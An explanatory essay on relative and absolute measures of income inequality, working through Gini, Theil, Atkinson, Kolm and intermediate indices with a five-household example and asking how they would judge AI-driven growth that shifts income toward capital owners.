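# Relative and absolute measures of inequality in judging the economic effects of AI

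## What relative and absolute measures count

Relative measures of inequality depend on the ratios between incomes, and absolute measures depend on the differences between them. Suppose one person earns 10 and another earns 20. If both incomes double, the ratio is still two but the difference grows from ten to twenty, so a relative measure shows no change and an absolute measure shows a large one. The choice of measure matters much more when an economy grows fast than when incomes stand still, and many forecasters expect AI to speed up growth while moving income from workers to owners of capital.

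Between 2019 and 2025, wage inequality in the United States fell by a relative measure and rose by an absolute one. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns for higher pay, reports in *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* that the hourly wage at the 10th percentile (a tenth of workers earn less) rose 15.0 percent after inflation, to $14.56, while the wage at the 90th percentile rose 7.4 percent, to $64.52. These figures imply 2019 wages of about $12.66 and $60.07. The higher wage was therefore 4.7 times the lower one in 2019 and 4.4 times in 2025, but the gap between them grew from $47.41 to $49.96 an hour. The low wage rose by a larger percentage, but the high wage rose by more dollars, $4.45 an hour compared with $1.90.

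Ordinary language can hide whether a measure is relative or absolute. *Strong wage growth for low-wage workers bucks the historic trend* (Gould, deCourcy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, has a heading about a narrowing "wage gap" over a chart of the wage ratio. Most readers would take a gap to mean a difference, and the difference in dollars had grown.

Relative and absolute measures often agree. Since 1979 the 90th-percentile wage has grown by 64.1 percent and the 10th-percentile wage by 28.6 percent, raising the ratio between them from about 3.5 to 4.4 and the difference from about $28 to $50. When incomes are growing and those of the rich grow by a larger percentage, the difference always widens too. The measures disagree when the incomes of the poor grow by a larger percentage, but not by enough to keep the difference from widening.

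The much more public dispute over globalization has the same source. Ravallion (2004), in *Competing Concepts of Inequality in the Globalization Debate*, asked why supporters and critics of globalization made opposite claims about inequality when both had access to much the same data. He attributed this partly to the fact that nearly all economic research on world inequality used relative measures, while the critics often seemed to have in mind the "income gap between rich and poor", a difference that better data would not have resolved.

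### Income, wealth and the labour share

Income is what a household receives over a period, usually a year, from wages, salaries and the things it owns. Wealth is the value of those things at one moment, minus debts. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* defines capital as everything productive besides labour, such as the chair and scissors in a barber's shop. Wealth overlaps with capital but is not the same, because it is someone's ownership of the equipment rather than the equipment itself.

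National income divides into a labour share, which goes to people for their work, and a capital share, which goes to owners of capital. Trammell puts the capital share in developed countries at 20 to 40 percent historically, which leaves 60 to 80 percent for labour.

The split of national income between labour and capital matters for inequality because ownership is far more unequal than income. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) reports that the highest-earning fifth of American households took 52 percent of all income in 2024, while the lowest fifth took 3 percent. The top tenth of households by wealth hold 59 percent of it, and the bottom half hold less than 3 percent. If AI moves some national income from labour to capital, most of it goes to households that already had more. The percentage of the total that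 the richest group holds is called a top share. It is a relative measure, because it does not change when everyone's income doubles.

### Scale invariance and translation invariance

Whether a measure of inequality is relative or absolute depends on which changes in people's amounts leave it the same. Subramanian (2014), in *Dividing a cake (or) Distributional values in the measurement of economic inequality*, explains this with two people who have 4 and 6 units of a cake. If the cake doubles in size and they have 8 and 12 units, scale invariance requires that inequality stay the same, because both amounts have changed by the same percentage. An index that meets this requirement is a relative measure. Nearly all the indices that economists use are relative.

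Translation invariance requires that inequality stay the same when everyone's money changes by the same amount. If two people have 4 and 6 and each receives 10 more, they have 14 and 16. Absolute measures, such as the standard deviation, meet this requirement, so they give the same value for both pairs.

For two people, an index that met both requirements would be useless because it would give every unequal pair of incomes the same score. Subtracting 4 from each income in the pair (4, 6) gives (0, 2), which must have the same score under translation invariance. Multiplying both by 50 gives (0, 100), which must have the same score under scale invariance. Similar steps can turn any unequal pair into any other. An index that scores some unequal pairs as more unequal than others must therefore violate at least one requirement. Some economists give up both and use intermediate measures, which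 rise when all incomes grow in the same proportion and fall when all grow by the same sum.

### One economy and its Gini coefficients

The best-known relative measure, the Gini coefficient, is the average difference between two randomly drawn incomes, divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and, in a large population, approaches 1 when one person has all the income.

For example, suppose five households have yearly incomes, in thousands, of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150, with a mean of 60. There are ten pairs of households, and the differences within them, from 10 between the two poorest to 130 between the poorest and the richest, add up to 580. If one household is drawn at random and put back before a second is drawn, there are 25 equally likely outcomes. Each pair turns up in two of them, and in the other five the same household is drawn twice, so the difference is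 zero. The average difference is therefore 2 × 580 / 25, or 46.4. Dividing this by twice the mean, 120, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.387.

The absolute Gini is the Gini coefficient multiplied by mean income, here 0.387 × 60, or 23.2. It equals half the average income difference between two randomly drawn households. Because it is an amount of money, comparing it across years requires adjusting for inflation.

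The absolute Gini is the ordinary Gini coefficient multiplied by mean income, so the two can rank a pair of distributions differently only when the means differ. If total income and the number of people are fixed, any transfer that lowers one measure also lowers the other. If mean income doubles, the ordinary Gini has to fall by more than half for the absolute Gini to fall.

### Five futures

Here are five possible futures for the five households. Total income doubles in the first three, which differ only in who gets the increase.

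| Future | Incomes (thousands) | Mean | Gini | Absolute Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20, 30, 40, 60, 150 | 60 | 0.387 | 23.2 |
| Doubling | 40, 60, 80, 120, 300 | 120 | 0.387 | 46.4 |
| Equal grants | 80, 90, 100, 120, 210 | 120 | 0.193 | 23.2 |
| Catching up | 50, 70, 90, 120, 270 | 120 | 0.327 | 39.2 |
| Owners' boom | 30, 45, 60, 90, 450 | 135 | 0.524 | 70.8 |
| Slump | 10, 15, 25, 45, 130 | 45 | 0.48 | 21.6 |

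When every income doubles, the Gini coefficient stays the same by construction and the absolute Gini doubles. VoxEU (2016) reports a real-world example from the economist Finn Tarp, in which two people in Vietnam living on $1 and $10 a day in 1986 would have $8 and $80 a day after thirty years of the country's growth. The ratio between their incomes is ten in both years, while the difference grows from $9 to $72 a day.

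In the equal-grants future, each household gets 60 more. The differences between households stay the same, so the absolute Gini does not change. The ordinary Gini halves because it divides those differences by the mean, which doubles from 60 to 120. *Bias analysis of a linear order-statistic inequality index estimator* (2026), a statistics paper on a wide family of Gini-type indices, shows that adding c to every income multiplies the index by mean/(mean + c), which here is 60/120.

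In the catching-up future, which resembles American wages after 2019, incomes grow faster for poorer households, rising 150 percent for the poorest and 80 percent for the richest. The Gini falls from 0.387 to 0.327, which most economists would read as good news. But the absolute Gini rises by more than two thirds, because the richest household receives 120 of the 300 in extra income and the poorest receives 30. The world followed this pattern between 1975 and 2010, when the global Gini fell from 0.739 to 0.631 and the absolute Gini rose steeply, according to figures from the University of Oxford.

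The owners' boom is a crude picture of what many people fear from AI. Four households' incomes grow by half, a very large gain by ordinary standards, while the income of the fifth, which owns most of the capital, triples. Both relative and absolute inequality rise a lot.

In the slump everyone loses. The two poorest households lose half of what they had and the richest loses 13 percent, so the Gini rises to 0.48. In money, the richest household loses 20 and the poorest 10, and the absolute Gini falls slightly, to 21.6. This is an awkward result for absolute measures, and it also occurs in real data. UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's institute for development economics, calculated the global absolute Gini from 1950 to 2019 and found that only deep recessions seemed to lower it, and only temporarily.

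Compared with the starting point, the two measures move in the same direction in only one of the five futures, the owners' boom. They move in opposite directions in the catching-up and slump futures. In the doubling and equal-grants futures, one measure does not change while the other changes greatly.

Comparing the futures with one another gives a different impression, because the measures agree on seven of the ten possible comparisons. Both rank equal grants as more equal than catching up, catching up as more equal than the doubling, and the doubling as more equal than the owners' boom. All three disagreements involve the slump, which is the most equal future by the absolute Gini and the second most unequal by the ordinary one. In this example, the choice of measure therefore matters when judging whether growth has made a society more or less equal, or when comparing a future with growth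 to one without it, but not when choosing among ways to share out a given amount of growth.

### The gap condition

The Gini summarises a whole population. For two parties, such as two workers, classes or countries, simple algebra gives the exact point at which the ratio and the difference start to move in the same direction.

Let the poorer party have income x and the richer party Rx. Over some period, their incomes grow by the fractions p and r respectively. The ratio of their incomes changes from R to R(1 + r)/(1 + p), so it falls whenever the poorer party's income grows at a faster rate (p > r), however small the difference.

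The new gap is Rx(1 + r) − x(1 + p). Subtracting the old gap, Rx − x, gives a change of x(Rr − p), so the gap shrinks only if p is larger than Rr. When both parties are growing, the poorer party must therefore grow more than R times as fast as the richer one. This is the gap condition. It arises because, as Aart Kraay states in the World Bank's *Convergence or Catch-Up?*, the same growth rate on a larger base produces a larger absolute increase.

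When the starting ratio is large, the low income has to grow much faster than the high one to keep the gap from widening. In the American case R was about 4.7 and the high wage grew by 7.4 percent, so the low wage would have needed to grow by about 35 percent, to $17.11 an hour, to keep the gap at its 2019 level. It grew by 15 percent, which was unusually fast compared with the previous forty years. In the catching-up future, the richest household starts with 7.5 times the income of the poorest and its income grows by 80 percent, so the poorest household's income would have needed to grow by 600 percent to hold the gap at 130. *Are We Measuring Inequality the Wrong Way?*, from Economics from the Top Down, quotes an example from the anthropologist Jason Hickel to argue against his conclusion. In the example, a poor country goes from $500 to $1,000 per person while a rich one goes from $50,000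 to $75,000, and the gap grows from $49,500 to $74,000. To prevent that, the poor country would have had to reach $25,500, a rise of 5,000 percent.

Growth can eventually close the gap even if the gap widens at first. R is the ratio at the start of each period, so if the poorer party keeps growing faster, R keeps falling, and so does the growth rate needed to narrow the gap. In an example from ULearnGo's textbook passage *The Slowness of Convergence*, a rich country starts at $40,000 a head and grows by 2 percent a year, while a poorer one starts at $4,000 and grows by 7 percent. After 30 years they have $72,450 and $30,450. The ratio has dropped from 10 to 2.4, while the gap has risen from $36,000 to $42,000. But 7 percent is 3.5 times 2 percent, so the gap stops growing once the ratio falls to 3.5, which happens after about 22 years, when the gap is roughly $44,100. By year 30 it is already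 shrinking, and if both countries kept up their pace it would be gone after about 48 years. A widening gap is therefore compatible with movement toward equality if the faster growth lasts, though that is usually in doubt.

The same formula applies when incomes fall. In the slump the richest household loses 13 percent of its income, so the money gap would widen only if the poorest lost more than 7.5 times that share, or 100 percent. The poorest household loses 50 percent, and the gap narrows from 130 to 120.

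In public debate, "absolute" often refers to the living standard of the poor, meaning what they can consume regardless of what others have, rather than to the gap between households. For example, near.blog's *AI -> inequality++* points out that inequality in wealth need not leave anyone "less wealthy in absolute terms". In the owners' boom, every household is better off in that sense, even though the absolute Gini has tripled.

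## How the indices are built

Economists have dozens of formulas that turn a list of incomes into one number, including the Gini coefficient and the absolute Gini. Choosing among them involves more than deciding between ratios and differences, because two relative indices can rank the same two countries in opposite orders, and so can two absolute indices.

### The main indices

The table gives the common formulas and their values for the five households with incomes of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150 thousand. In the formulas, x is a household's income, μ is the mean (here 60), "average" means the average over all households, and ln is the natural logarithm.

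| Index | Kind | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top share (richest fifth) | relative | income of the top group / total income | 50% |
| Coefficient of variation | relative | standard deviation / μ | 0.782 |
| Theil index | relative | average of (x/μ) ln(x/μ) | 0.262 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 1 | relative | 1 − (geometric mean / μ) | 0.226 |
| Atkinson index, other ε | relative | 1 − [average of (x/μ)^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) | 0.367 for ε = 2 |
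| Top income gap (richest fifth) | absolute | mean of the top group − μ | 90 thousand |
| Variance | absolute | average of (x − μ)² | 2,200 |
| Standard deviation | absolute | square root of the variance | 46.9 thousand |
| Kolm index | absolute | (1/η) ln[average of e^(η(μ − x))] | 22.8 thousand for η = 0.05 |

The variance is calculated from each household's distance from the mean: −40, −30, −20, 0 and 90. The squares of these distances add up to 11,000, and dividing by the five households gives a variance of 2,200. Squaring gives large distances extra weight, so the richest household accounts for 8,100 of the 11,000. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is in units of money again. Dividing it by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, just as dividing the absolute Gini by the mean gives the Gini.

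The absolute counterpart of the top income share is the top income gap, which Bossert, D'Ambrosio and Kamaga (2020) define in *Extreme values, means, and inequality measurement* as the mean income of the top group minus the mean income of the whole population. Both measures ignore how the rest of the population shares its income. Bossert and colleagues acknowledge that such measures are coarse, but they found that some of them closely track fuller indices such as the Gini, which makes them useful where data on the whole population are missing.

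A Theil index of 0.262 has no familiar interpretation, but unlike the Gini, the index splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Suppose the richest household is an owner and the other four, which together have half the income, are workers. The difference between the two groups' mean incomes contributes 0.2231 to the total of 0.2615, and the spread among the workers contributes 0.0384, so about 85 percent of the inequality lies between the owner and the workers. Moyes (2009), in *Mesurer les inégalités économiques*, a French survey of the field, reports a theorem by the economist Anthony Shorrocks that only one family of relative indices, which includes Theil's, splits in this way. The variance also splits, with 2,025 between the groups and 175 within them.

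### Transfers and Lorenz curves

Nearly every index in use obeys the transfer principle, under which inequality must fall when money moves from a richer household to a poorer one, as long as the transfer is not so large that they swap places. If the richest of the five households gives 10 to the poorest, the incomes become 30, 30, 40, 60 and 140. The Gini drops from 0.387 to 0.333, the absolute Gini from 23.2 to 20 and the variance from 2,200 to 1,720. Top shares obey the principle only in part. With the original incomes, for example, a transfer of 5 from the household with 60 to the household with 20 leaves the top share at 50 percent.

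*Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) traces the principle to the economists Arthur Pigou (1912) and Hugh Dalton (1920), and also lists two less contentious requirements. Inequality must not change when two people swap incomes or when the whole population is copied, so (5, 10) and (5, 10, 5, 10) are equally unequal. Relative and absolute indices can both meet all three requirements, because none of them involves a change in average income. A transfer, for example, moves money without adding any.

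Lorenz curves show when all the indices of one kind must agree. Each curve ranks households from poorest to richest and adds up their incomes in that order. The relative Lorenz curve gives the share of all income that the poorest 20 percent, 40 percent and so on receive. The generalised Lorenz curve multiplies those shares by mean income. The absolute Lorenz curve subtracts from the generalised curve what the same households would have if everyone received the mean, so it measures their shortfall. The table gives the three curves at the starting point and in the catching-up future, in which the five households have 50, 70, 90, 120 and 270.

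| Poorest part of the population | Relative curve | Generalised curve (thousands) | Absolute curve (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.7% → 8.3% | 4 → 10 | −8 → −14 |
| 40% | 16.7% → 20% | 10 → 24 | −14 → −24 |
| 60% | 30% → 35% | 18 → 42 | −18 → −30 |
| 80% | 50% → 55% | 30 → 66 | −18 → −30 |
| 100% | 100% → 100% | 60 → 120 | 0 → 0 |

If one relative Lorenz curve never falls below another, no relative index that meets the three requirements can give the first distribution a higher inequality score. The same holds for absolute Lorenz curves and absolute indices. If one generalised Lorenz curve lies above another, its distribution ranks as better under every welfare function that increases when incomes rise and when money is transferred from richer to poorer people.

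In the catching-up future, the relative curve rises and the absolute curve falls at every point below 100 percent. Every relative index therefore shows a fall in inequality and every absolute index shows a rise, so choosing a better index within either family can't settle the disagreement. The generalised curve also rises everywhere, so people who favour relative measures and people who favour absolute ones can still agree that the change was good.

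Relative and absolute indices also rank real countries differently. Moyes compares household incomes after taxes and benefits, adjusted for household size, in seven rich countries. Norway's relative Lorenz curve lies above Germany's, but its absolute curve lies below. Norway is therefore more equal than Germany by every relative index but less equal by every absolute index. The United States is the least equal of the seven by both kinds of curve.

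When two curves cross, indices from the same family can rank the countries differently. Canada's relative curve crosses the United Kingdom's, and the Atkinson index ranks Canada as more equal when ε is 2 (0.252 against 0.279) but slightly less equal when ε is 3.5 (0.427 against 0.424). Their absolute curves also cross, and the Kolm ranking reverses in the same way as the index's parameter rises.

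### Why no useful index is both relative and absolute

With two people, a few rounds of adding the same sum to both incomes and multiplying both by the same number can turn any unequal pair of incomes into any other. This does not work for the five households, because the gap between the two richest is nine times the gap between the two poorest, and neither operation changes that ratio. The general proof therefore also assumes continuity, which means that a tiny change in incomes must not make the score jump.

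Suppose a continuous index is both scale invariant and translation invariant. Any list of incomes with mean μ can be shrunk toward the mean by replacing each income x with μ + λ(x − μ), where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at one half, the five incomes become 40, 45, 50, 60 and 105. The new income equals λx + (1 − λ)μ, which is the old income multiplied by λ plus a sum that is the same for everyone. Scale invariance means the multiplication doesn't change the score, and translation invariance means the addition doesn't either, so the shrunken distribution has the same score as the original.

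This holds for every λ above zero. With λ at 0.01, the incomes are 59.6, 59.7, 59.8, 60 and 60.9, and their score must still equal that of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150. As λ approaches zero, all the incomes approach 60, so by continuity the original distribution has the same score as perfect equality. The choice of incomes was arbitrary, and translation invariance gives all perfectly equal distributions the same score, so the index has the same value for every distribution.

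Giving up continuity does not help much. The richest household's distance from the mean, divided by the standard deviation, is about 1.92 for the five households both before and after the shrinking, so it meets both invariance requirements. But this ratio measures how lopsided a distribution is rather than how unequal it is. It also breaks the transfer principle. Pulling every income toward the mean amounts to a series of transfers from richer households to poorer ones, so measured inequality should fall, but the ratio stays the same.

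The same reasoning shows that relative and absolute indices must diverge when total income changes. Doubling every income is the same as doubling each income's distance from the mean, which is the reverse of a transfer to the poor, and then adding the original mean to every income. Moyes notes that an absolute index that obeys the transfer principle must therefore rise when all incomes grow in proportion. A relative index that obeys it must fall when every household receives the same grant.

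An index can be both translation-invariant (absolute) and continuous, as the standard deviation is, although Subramanian argues that these properties conflict even without scale invariance. In Subramanian's example, adding 99 to each income in the pair (0, 1) gives (99, 100), which is almost the same as (100, 100), so an absolute index must treat a case in which one person has everything almost like perfect equality. The standard deviation does this without contradiction. It is 0.5 for the first two pairs and 0 for the third, and 0.5 is small only because a gap of 1 is small. The example does show that no absolute index can reserve a special score for complete concentration. Subramanian also points out a weakness of relative indices, which must give (0, 1) and (0, 100) the same score, although the richer person has gained 99 and the poorer person nothing.

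### Welfare functions behind the indices

The Atkinson and Kolm indices come from welfare functions, formulas that rank income distributions by how good they are, counting both the size and the spread of incomes. To build either index, one first finds the income that, if every household had it, would make the distribution exactly as good as the actual one. Moyes calls this income the equal equivalent. It is lower than the mean whenever the welfare function penalizes inequality, and the shortfall measures the loss from inequality.

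Suppose each household's welfare is the logarithm of its income, so every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. The equal equivalent is then the geometric mean, which is 46.4 thousand for the five households. If every household had that income, total welfare would be the same as with the actual incomes, which average 60 thousand. Inequality therefore wastes 13.6 thousand per household, or 22.6 percent of the mean, and that percentage is the Atkinson index with ε at 1.

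The parameter ε sets how much more an extra dollar counts for a poorer household. At ε = 1, a dollar counts twice as much for a household with half the income, and at ε = 2 it counts four times as much. At ε = 0 the distribution makes no difference, and as ε grows without limit only the poorest household matters. The weights depend on ratios of incomes, so the index does too.

The Kolm index replaces these weights with ones that depend on differences. With η at 0.05 per thousand, a dollar to a household with 20 counts about 1.65 times as much as a dollar to a household with 30, and the ratio is the same for households with 120 and 130. The equal equivalent for the five households is 37.2, and the Kolm index is its shortfall from the mean, 22.8. If every household receives another 60, the index stays at 22.8. The shortfall under logarithmic welfare falls from 13.6 to 7.3, because logarithmic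 welfare gives the same gaps less weight when everyone is richer.

For welfare functions that add up a score for each household, choosing between a relative and an absolute index means deciding whose extra dollar matters more. Moyes reports that, among these functions, only Atkinson's make the percentage shortfall a relative index, and only exponential functions like Kolm's make the money shortfall an absolute index.

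The Gini is different because its welfare function depends on a household's rank. For five households, it gives the richest a weight of 1, the next 3, then 5, 7 and 9 for the poorest, and divides the weighted sum by 25. That comes to (150 + 180 + 200 + 210 + 180)/25, or 36.8. The same number results from two other calculations:

mean × (1 − Gini) = 60 × (1 − 0.387) = 36.8

mean − absolute Gini = 60 − 23.2 = 36.8

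One welfare function thus yields both a relative and an absolute inequality index. In *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, Ebert (1997) proves more generally that any welfare function that weights incomes only by rank, with more weight for lower ranks, is compatible with relative, absolute and many intermediate concepts of inequality. A researcher can therefore choose the welfare function and the inequality concept independently.

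Suppose two economists both accept the Gini welfare function, but one publishes the Gini and the other the absolute Gini. After the catching-up growth, the first reports a fall in inequality and the second a rise, yet both calculate that welfare rose from 36.8 to 80.8. They also rank all the cases in the same order: equal grants (96.8), catching up (80.8), doubling (73.6), the owners' boom (64.2), the starting point (36.8) and the slump (23.4). The slump narrows the absolute gaps, but the economist who publishes the absolute Gini still ranks it last. As long as only incomes are at stake, the two would never recommend different policies, and they disagree only about which part of the welfare calculation to call inequality.

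People with different welfare functions can still disagree about what to do. Someone with very little aversion to inequality ranks the owners' boom above the doubling because mean income is higher, 135 against 120, while the Gini welfare function ranks them the other way. All these functions also assume that an extra dollar for the richest household makes society better, if only slightly. People who think that large fortunes harm others, for instance by buying political power, will reject that assumption. They may care about the size of the gap or the ratio in itself, and the identity between the two calculations does not determine which one to watch.

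### Dollars, cents and unit consistency

Relative indices have the obvious attraction of giving the same result in any currency. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* asks that measures ignore "the economy's total amount of wealth or the units" in which people count it, as if these were the same requirement. *Integrated expectile-based measures of inequality* (2026) proposes a new family of indices but still takes scale invariance as a basic axiom. In *Inequality, Poverty, Two Invariance Conditions, and a Product Rule*, Subramanian (2016) suggests that independence from the unit of money may explain much of the near-universal appeal of relative measures. But counting in cents instead of dollars and making everyone a hundred times richer are different changes, even though both multiply every amount by 100. A researcher can hold that the first changes nothing of substance and that the second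 increases inequality.

Changing the unit of measurement does not change how most absolute indices rank distributions. An absolute Gini of $23,200 becomes 2.32 million cents, and every other absolute Gini grows by the same factor. The Kolm index is an exception, because its rankings can change with the unit if its parameter η stays fixed. Take two workplaces with five employees each and a mean wage of $12 an hour. In the first, four people earn $8 and one earns $28. In the second, one person earns $4 and four earn $14. With η at 0.01 and wages in dollars, the Kolm index is 0.31 for the first workplace and 0.08 for the second, so the first is more unequal. With wages in cents and η still at 0.01, the index is 378 for the first and 639 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

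The reversal happens because η is a rate per unit of money. A value of 0.01 per dollar equals 0.0001 for each cent, so keeping the number 0.01 after converting wages to cents makes the index a hundred times more averse to inequality. The index then depends almost entirely on the lowest wage, which is $4 in the second workplace. Converting η along with the wages restores the original ranking. The problem cannot arise when the two absolute Lorenz curves do not cross, because all absolute indices then agree, whatever the unit. Comparing countries or decades with the Kolm index still requires choosing exchange rates and price indices, and that choice can decide which society comes out as more unequal.

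The economist Buhong Zheng proposed a weaker requirement than scale invariance, called unit consistency. As Zheng (2004) defines it in *On Intermediate Measures of Inequality*, an index is unit-consistent if changing the unit of money never changes which of two distributions is more unequal, even if it changes their scores. Every relative index meets this requirement, as the World Bank's *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* points out. Some absolute indices also meet it, including the variance, the standard deviation, the absolute Gini and the top income gap, but the Kolm index with a fixed parameter does not. The need to compare dollars with rupees is therefore a good argument against some absolute indices, but not against absolute measurement in general.

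### Measures in between

The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm drew attention to the problem in 1976. He called relative measures "rightist" and absolute measures "leftist", and proposed "centrist" measures between them, also called intermediate measures. Many formulas qualify, because there are many ways to combine proportional gains with equal absolute gains. They differ in how households must share extra income for inequality to stay the same.

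*Intermediate inequality* (Bossert and Pfingsten, 1990) combines the relative and absolute concepts, on the view that choosing between them requires a value judgement. Its parameter θ runs from 0 (absolute) to 1 (relative). For values in between, the formula amounts to adding a fixed sum c = (1 − θ)/θ to every income and then requiring scale invariance. An intermediate version of the Gini is therefore the absolute Gini divided by (mean + c). In the catching-up future, this index falls from 0.331 to 0.302 with c at 10 thousand, but rises from 0.193 to 0.218 with c at 60 thousand. The direction changes at c = 27 thousand. *Two Tunable Gini-Type Measures with U-Statistic Estimation* (2025) contains a related index, equal to the Gini of incomes after adding a sum that depends on the distribution.

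The approach has the same weakness as the Kolm index, because c is a sum of money and θ does not specify its unit. If θ is 0.02, c is 49, which means 49 thousand dollars when incomes are measured in thousands and 49 dollars when they are measured in dollars. In the catching-up future, measured inequality rises in the first case and falls in the second.

Ebert shows that if one fixed rule, made up of scaling and adding, determines which changes leave inequality the same for every distribution, the only possible concepts are the relative, the absolute, the Bossert–Pfingsten and one he calls ultra-rightist. Under the ultra-rightist concept, a change from (2,000, 4,000) to (3,000, 7,000) can leave inequality unchanged even though the richer person gains by a larger percentage. Ebert expects few people to adopt it. His result doesn't apply to other intermediate measures, because their rule depends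 on the current distribution.

*Intermediate inequality and welfare* (del Río and Ruiz-Castillo, 2000) treats inequality as unchanged when households share a fraction π of the extra income in proportion to what they already have and divide the rest equally. If total income doubles and π is one half, inequality stays the same when the five households end up with 60, 75, 90, 120 and 255. In the catching-up future they have 50, 70, 90, 120 and 270. The two poorest have less than these neutral amounts and the richest has more, so inequality has risen. Every index that obeys the transfer principle shows a rise for any π below two thirds and a fall for any π above three quarters. The advantage of this method is that people state their value judgement as a percentage that others can understand and dispute.

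In 1994 Manfred Krtscha proposed a measure that stays constant when extra income is shared out by a half-and-half rule, applied one unit of money at a time. As Subramanian describes it, half of the first extra rupee goes to people in proportion to their incomes and half is split equally among everyone. The second rupee follows the same rule, but with the proportions updated to include the first, and so on. When the mean rises by 1 percent in this way, every gap between incomes grows by about half a percent. Over many such steps, the gaps grow in proportion to the square root of the mean, so the squared gaps grow in proportion to the mean. The variance divided by the mean therefore stays constant, and this ratio is Krtscha's index. It also equals the coefficient of variation multiplied by the standard deviation.

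| Future | Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation (thousands) | Krtscha's index (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.782 | 46.9 | 36.7 |
| Doubling | 0.782 | 93.8 | 73.3 |
| Equal grants | 0.391 | 46.9 | 18.3 |
| Catching up | 0.654 | 78.5 | 51.3 |
| Owners' boom | 1.176 | 158.7 | 186.7 |
| Slump | 0.981 | 44.2 | 43.3 |

Krtscha's index doubles when all incomes double and halves when equal grants double the mean. In the catching-up future it rises by 40 percent, and the absolute measures rise too. In the slump it rises, as the relative measures do, and so avoids the absolute Gini's awkward implication that recessions reduce inequality. The index is also unit-consistent. In *Some axiomatics of inequality measurement, with specific reference to intermediate indices*, Krtscha (2017) later derived it from an axiom stricter than unit consistency but less strict than scale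 invariance.

Krtscha's index treats growth as neutral when half of the extra income follows existing shares and half is split equally, but there is little reason to choose an even split except that it is in the middle. The product formula does not single out this index, because multiplying any relative index by any absolute one gives an intermediate measure, as Subramanian shows. The index may not stay in the middle either. Zheng found that when inequality-neutral changes are repeated, every intermediate measure then in existence drifts toward a relative or an absolute one. In the Bossert–Pfingsten case, a c of 27 thousand matters a lot when the mean is 60 thousand and hardly at all when it is 6 million, so the index ends up behaving like a relative one. Krtscha's index drifts toward an absolute one, because neutral growth makes income shares more and more equal, until the half that follows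 existing shares is also split nearly equally. An index that is centrist for ordinary growth can therefore be close to one of the extremes after a very large boom. *New Unit-Consistent Intermediate Inequality Indices* (del Rio Otero and Alonso-Villar, 2007) proposes a class of indices meant to keep the same centrist attitude however much incomes grow.

Intermediate measures have often agreed with absolute ones when incomes were growing. In Spain between 1980–81 and 1990–91, relative inequality in household spending fell and absolute inequality rose. Del Río and Ruiz-Castillo, whose results Subramanian reports, found that intermediate inequality fell under only a small set of centrist attitudes. In rural India between 1983 and 2009–10, the coefficient of variation of consumption did not trend upward, while the standard deviation and Krtscha's index both rose. Azpitarte and Alonso-Villar (2014),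 in *On the Measurement of Intermediate Inequality*, found that inequality among Australian-born people fell in relative terms between 1999 and 2003 but rose by most centrist standards. When incomes grow, Krtscha's index falls less readily than a relative index. If the mean doubles and all gaps widen in the same proportion, a relative index falls as long as the gaps less than double, but Krtscha's index falls only if they widen by less than 41 percent.

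## Arguments for counting ratios and for counting differences

An intermediate measure is a compromise between counting ratios and counting differences, so anyone who uses one still needs to know the arguments for each. Economists have made most of these arguments. Philosophers have mostly asked whether and why inequality matters, but their answers are also relevant to the choice of measure.

### The unit of money

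A common argument for relative measures is that inequality can't depend on the currency used to measure income. But this doesn't rule out absolute measures, because some of them, such as the standard deviation and the absolute Gini, are unit-consistent, meaning that a change of unit changes their values but not how they rank distributions. Subramanian suggests that requiring an identical value in every unit may be needlessly strong. Mean income also changes when it is measured in cents instead of dollars, and people don't generally reject it for that reason.

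Relative measures still have a practical advantage. Ostasiewicz (2017), in *Comparing Some Properties of Leftist and Rightist Measures of Inequality*, points out that they can be used to compare how evenly different things are spread, such as incomes and lifespans. Absolute measures can't do that, and they need purchasing-power adjustments to compare countries. This is a good reason for a statistical office to publish the Gini coefficient, but it has no bearing on whether people become more unequal when all incomes double.

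### Size and distribution

Ebert notes that economists usually separate the size of income from its distribution. A rich society can be equal or unequal, and so can a poor one. The argument is that inequality should depend only on income shares, because they describe how people divide the total regardless of its size.

But distances from the mean also describe how income is divided. The five households have a mean income of 60 thousand and shares of 6.7, 10, 13.3, 20 and 50 percent. Their distances from the mean are −40, −30, −20, 0 and 90 thousand. Multiplying a household's share by total income gives its income, and so does adding its distance to the mean. Someone who wants to separate size from distribution can therefore use either kind of measure.

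A defender of ratios can reply that shares separate inequality from average income more cleanly than differences do. Any set of shares can go with any mean, but a household 40 below the mean would have an income of −10 if the mean were 30. In practice, though, people need a minimum to live on, so how unequal shares can be also depends on how rich the society is. Allègre's *Are our inequality indicators biased?* gives an example from the economist Branko Milanovic and colleagues. If 100 people each need 10 units to survive and total income is 1,050, one person can take at most 60, and the Gini cannot exceed 0.047. If total income is 2,000, it can reach 0.495. By the same reasoning, the highest possible Gini in the early 2000s was 0.557 in Nigeria and 0.982 in the United States.

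### Growth

Because of the gap condition, absolute measures rise in almost every growing economy, even when growth favours the poor. Many economists conclude that absolute measures must be mistaken, because it is hard to believe that almost all growth makes a society worse.

The argument treats "more unequal" as if it meant "worse". Hausman (2014) explains that someone can think inequality bad in itself and still prefer a more unequal society with more welfare. In his lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) calls people who value both equality and welfare pluralist egalitarians. Suppose everyone could have a welfare level of 150, or half could have 199 and half 200, or half could have 101 and half 200. Most pluralists would prefer the second outcome to the first, because people gain a lot and the inequality is tiny. They would prefer the first to the third,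 because the average gain is tiny and the inequality is large. A pluralist who uses the absolute Gini can therefore say that doubling every income made the households both more unequal and much better off.

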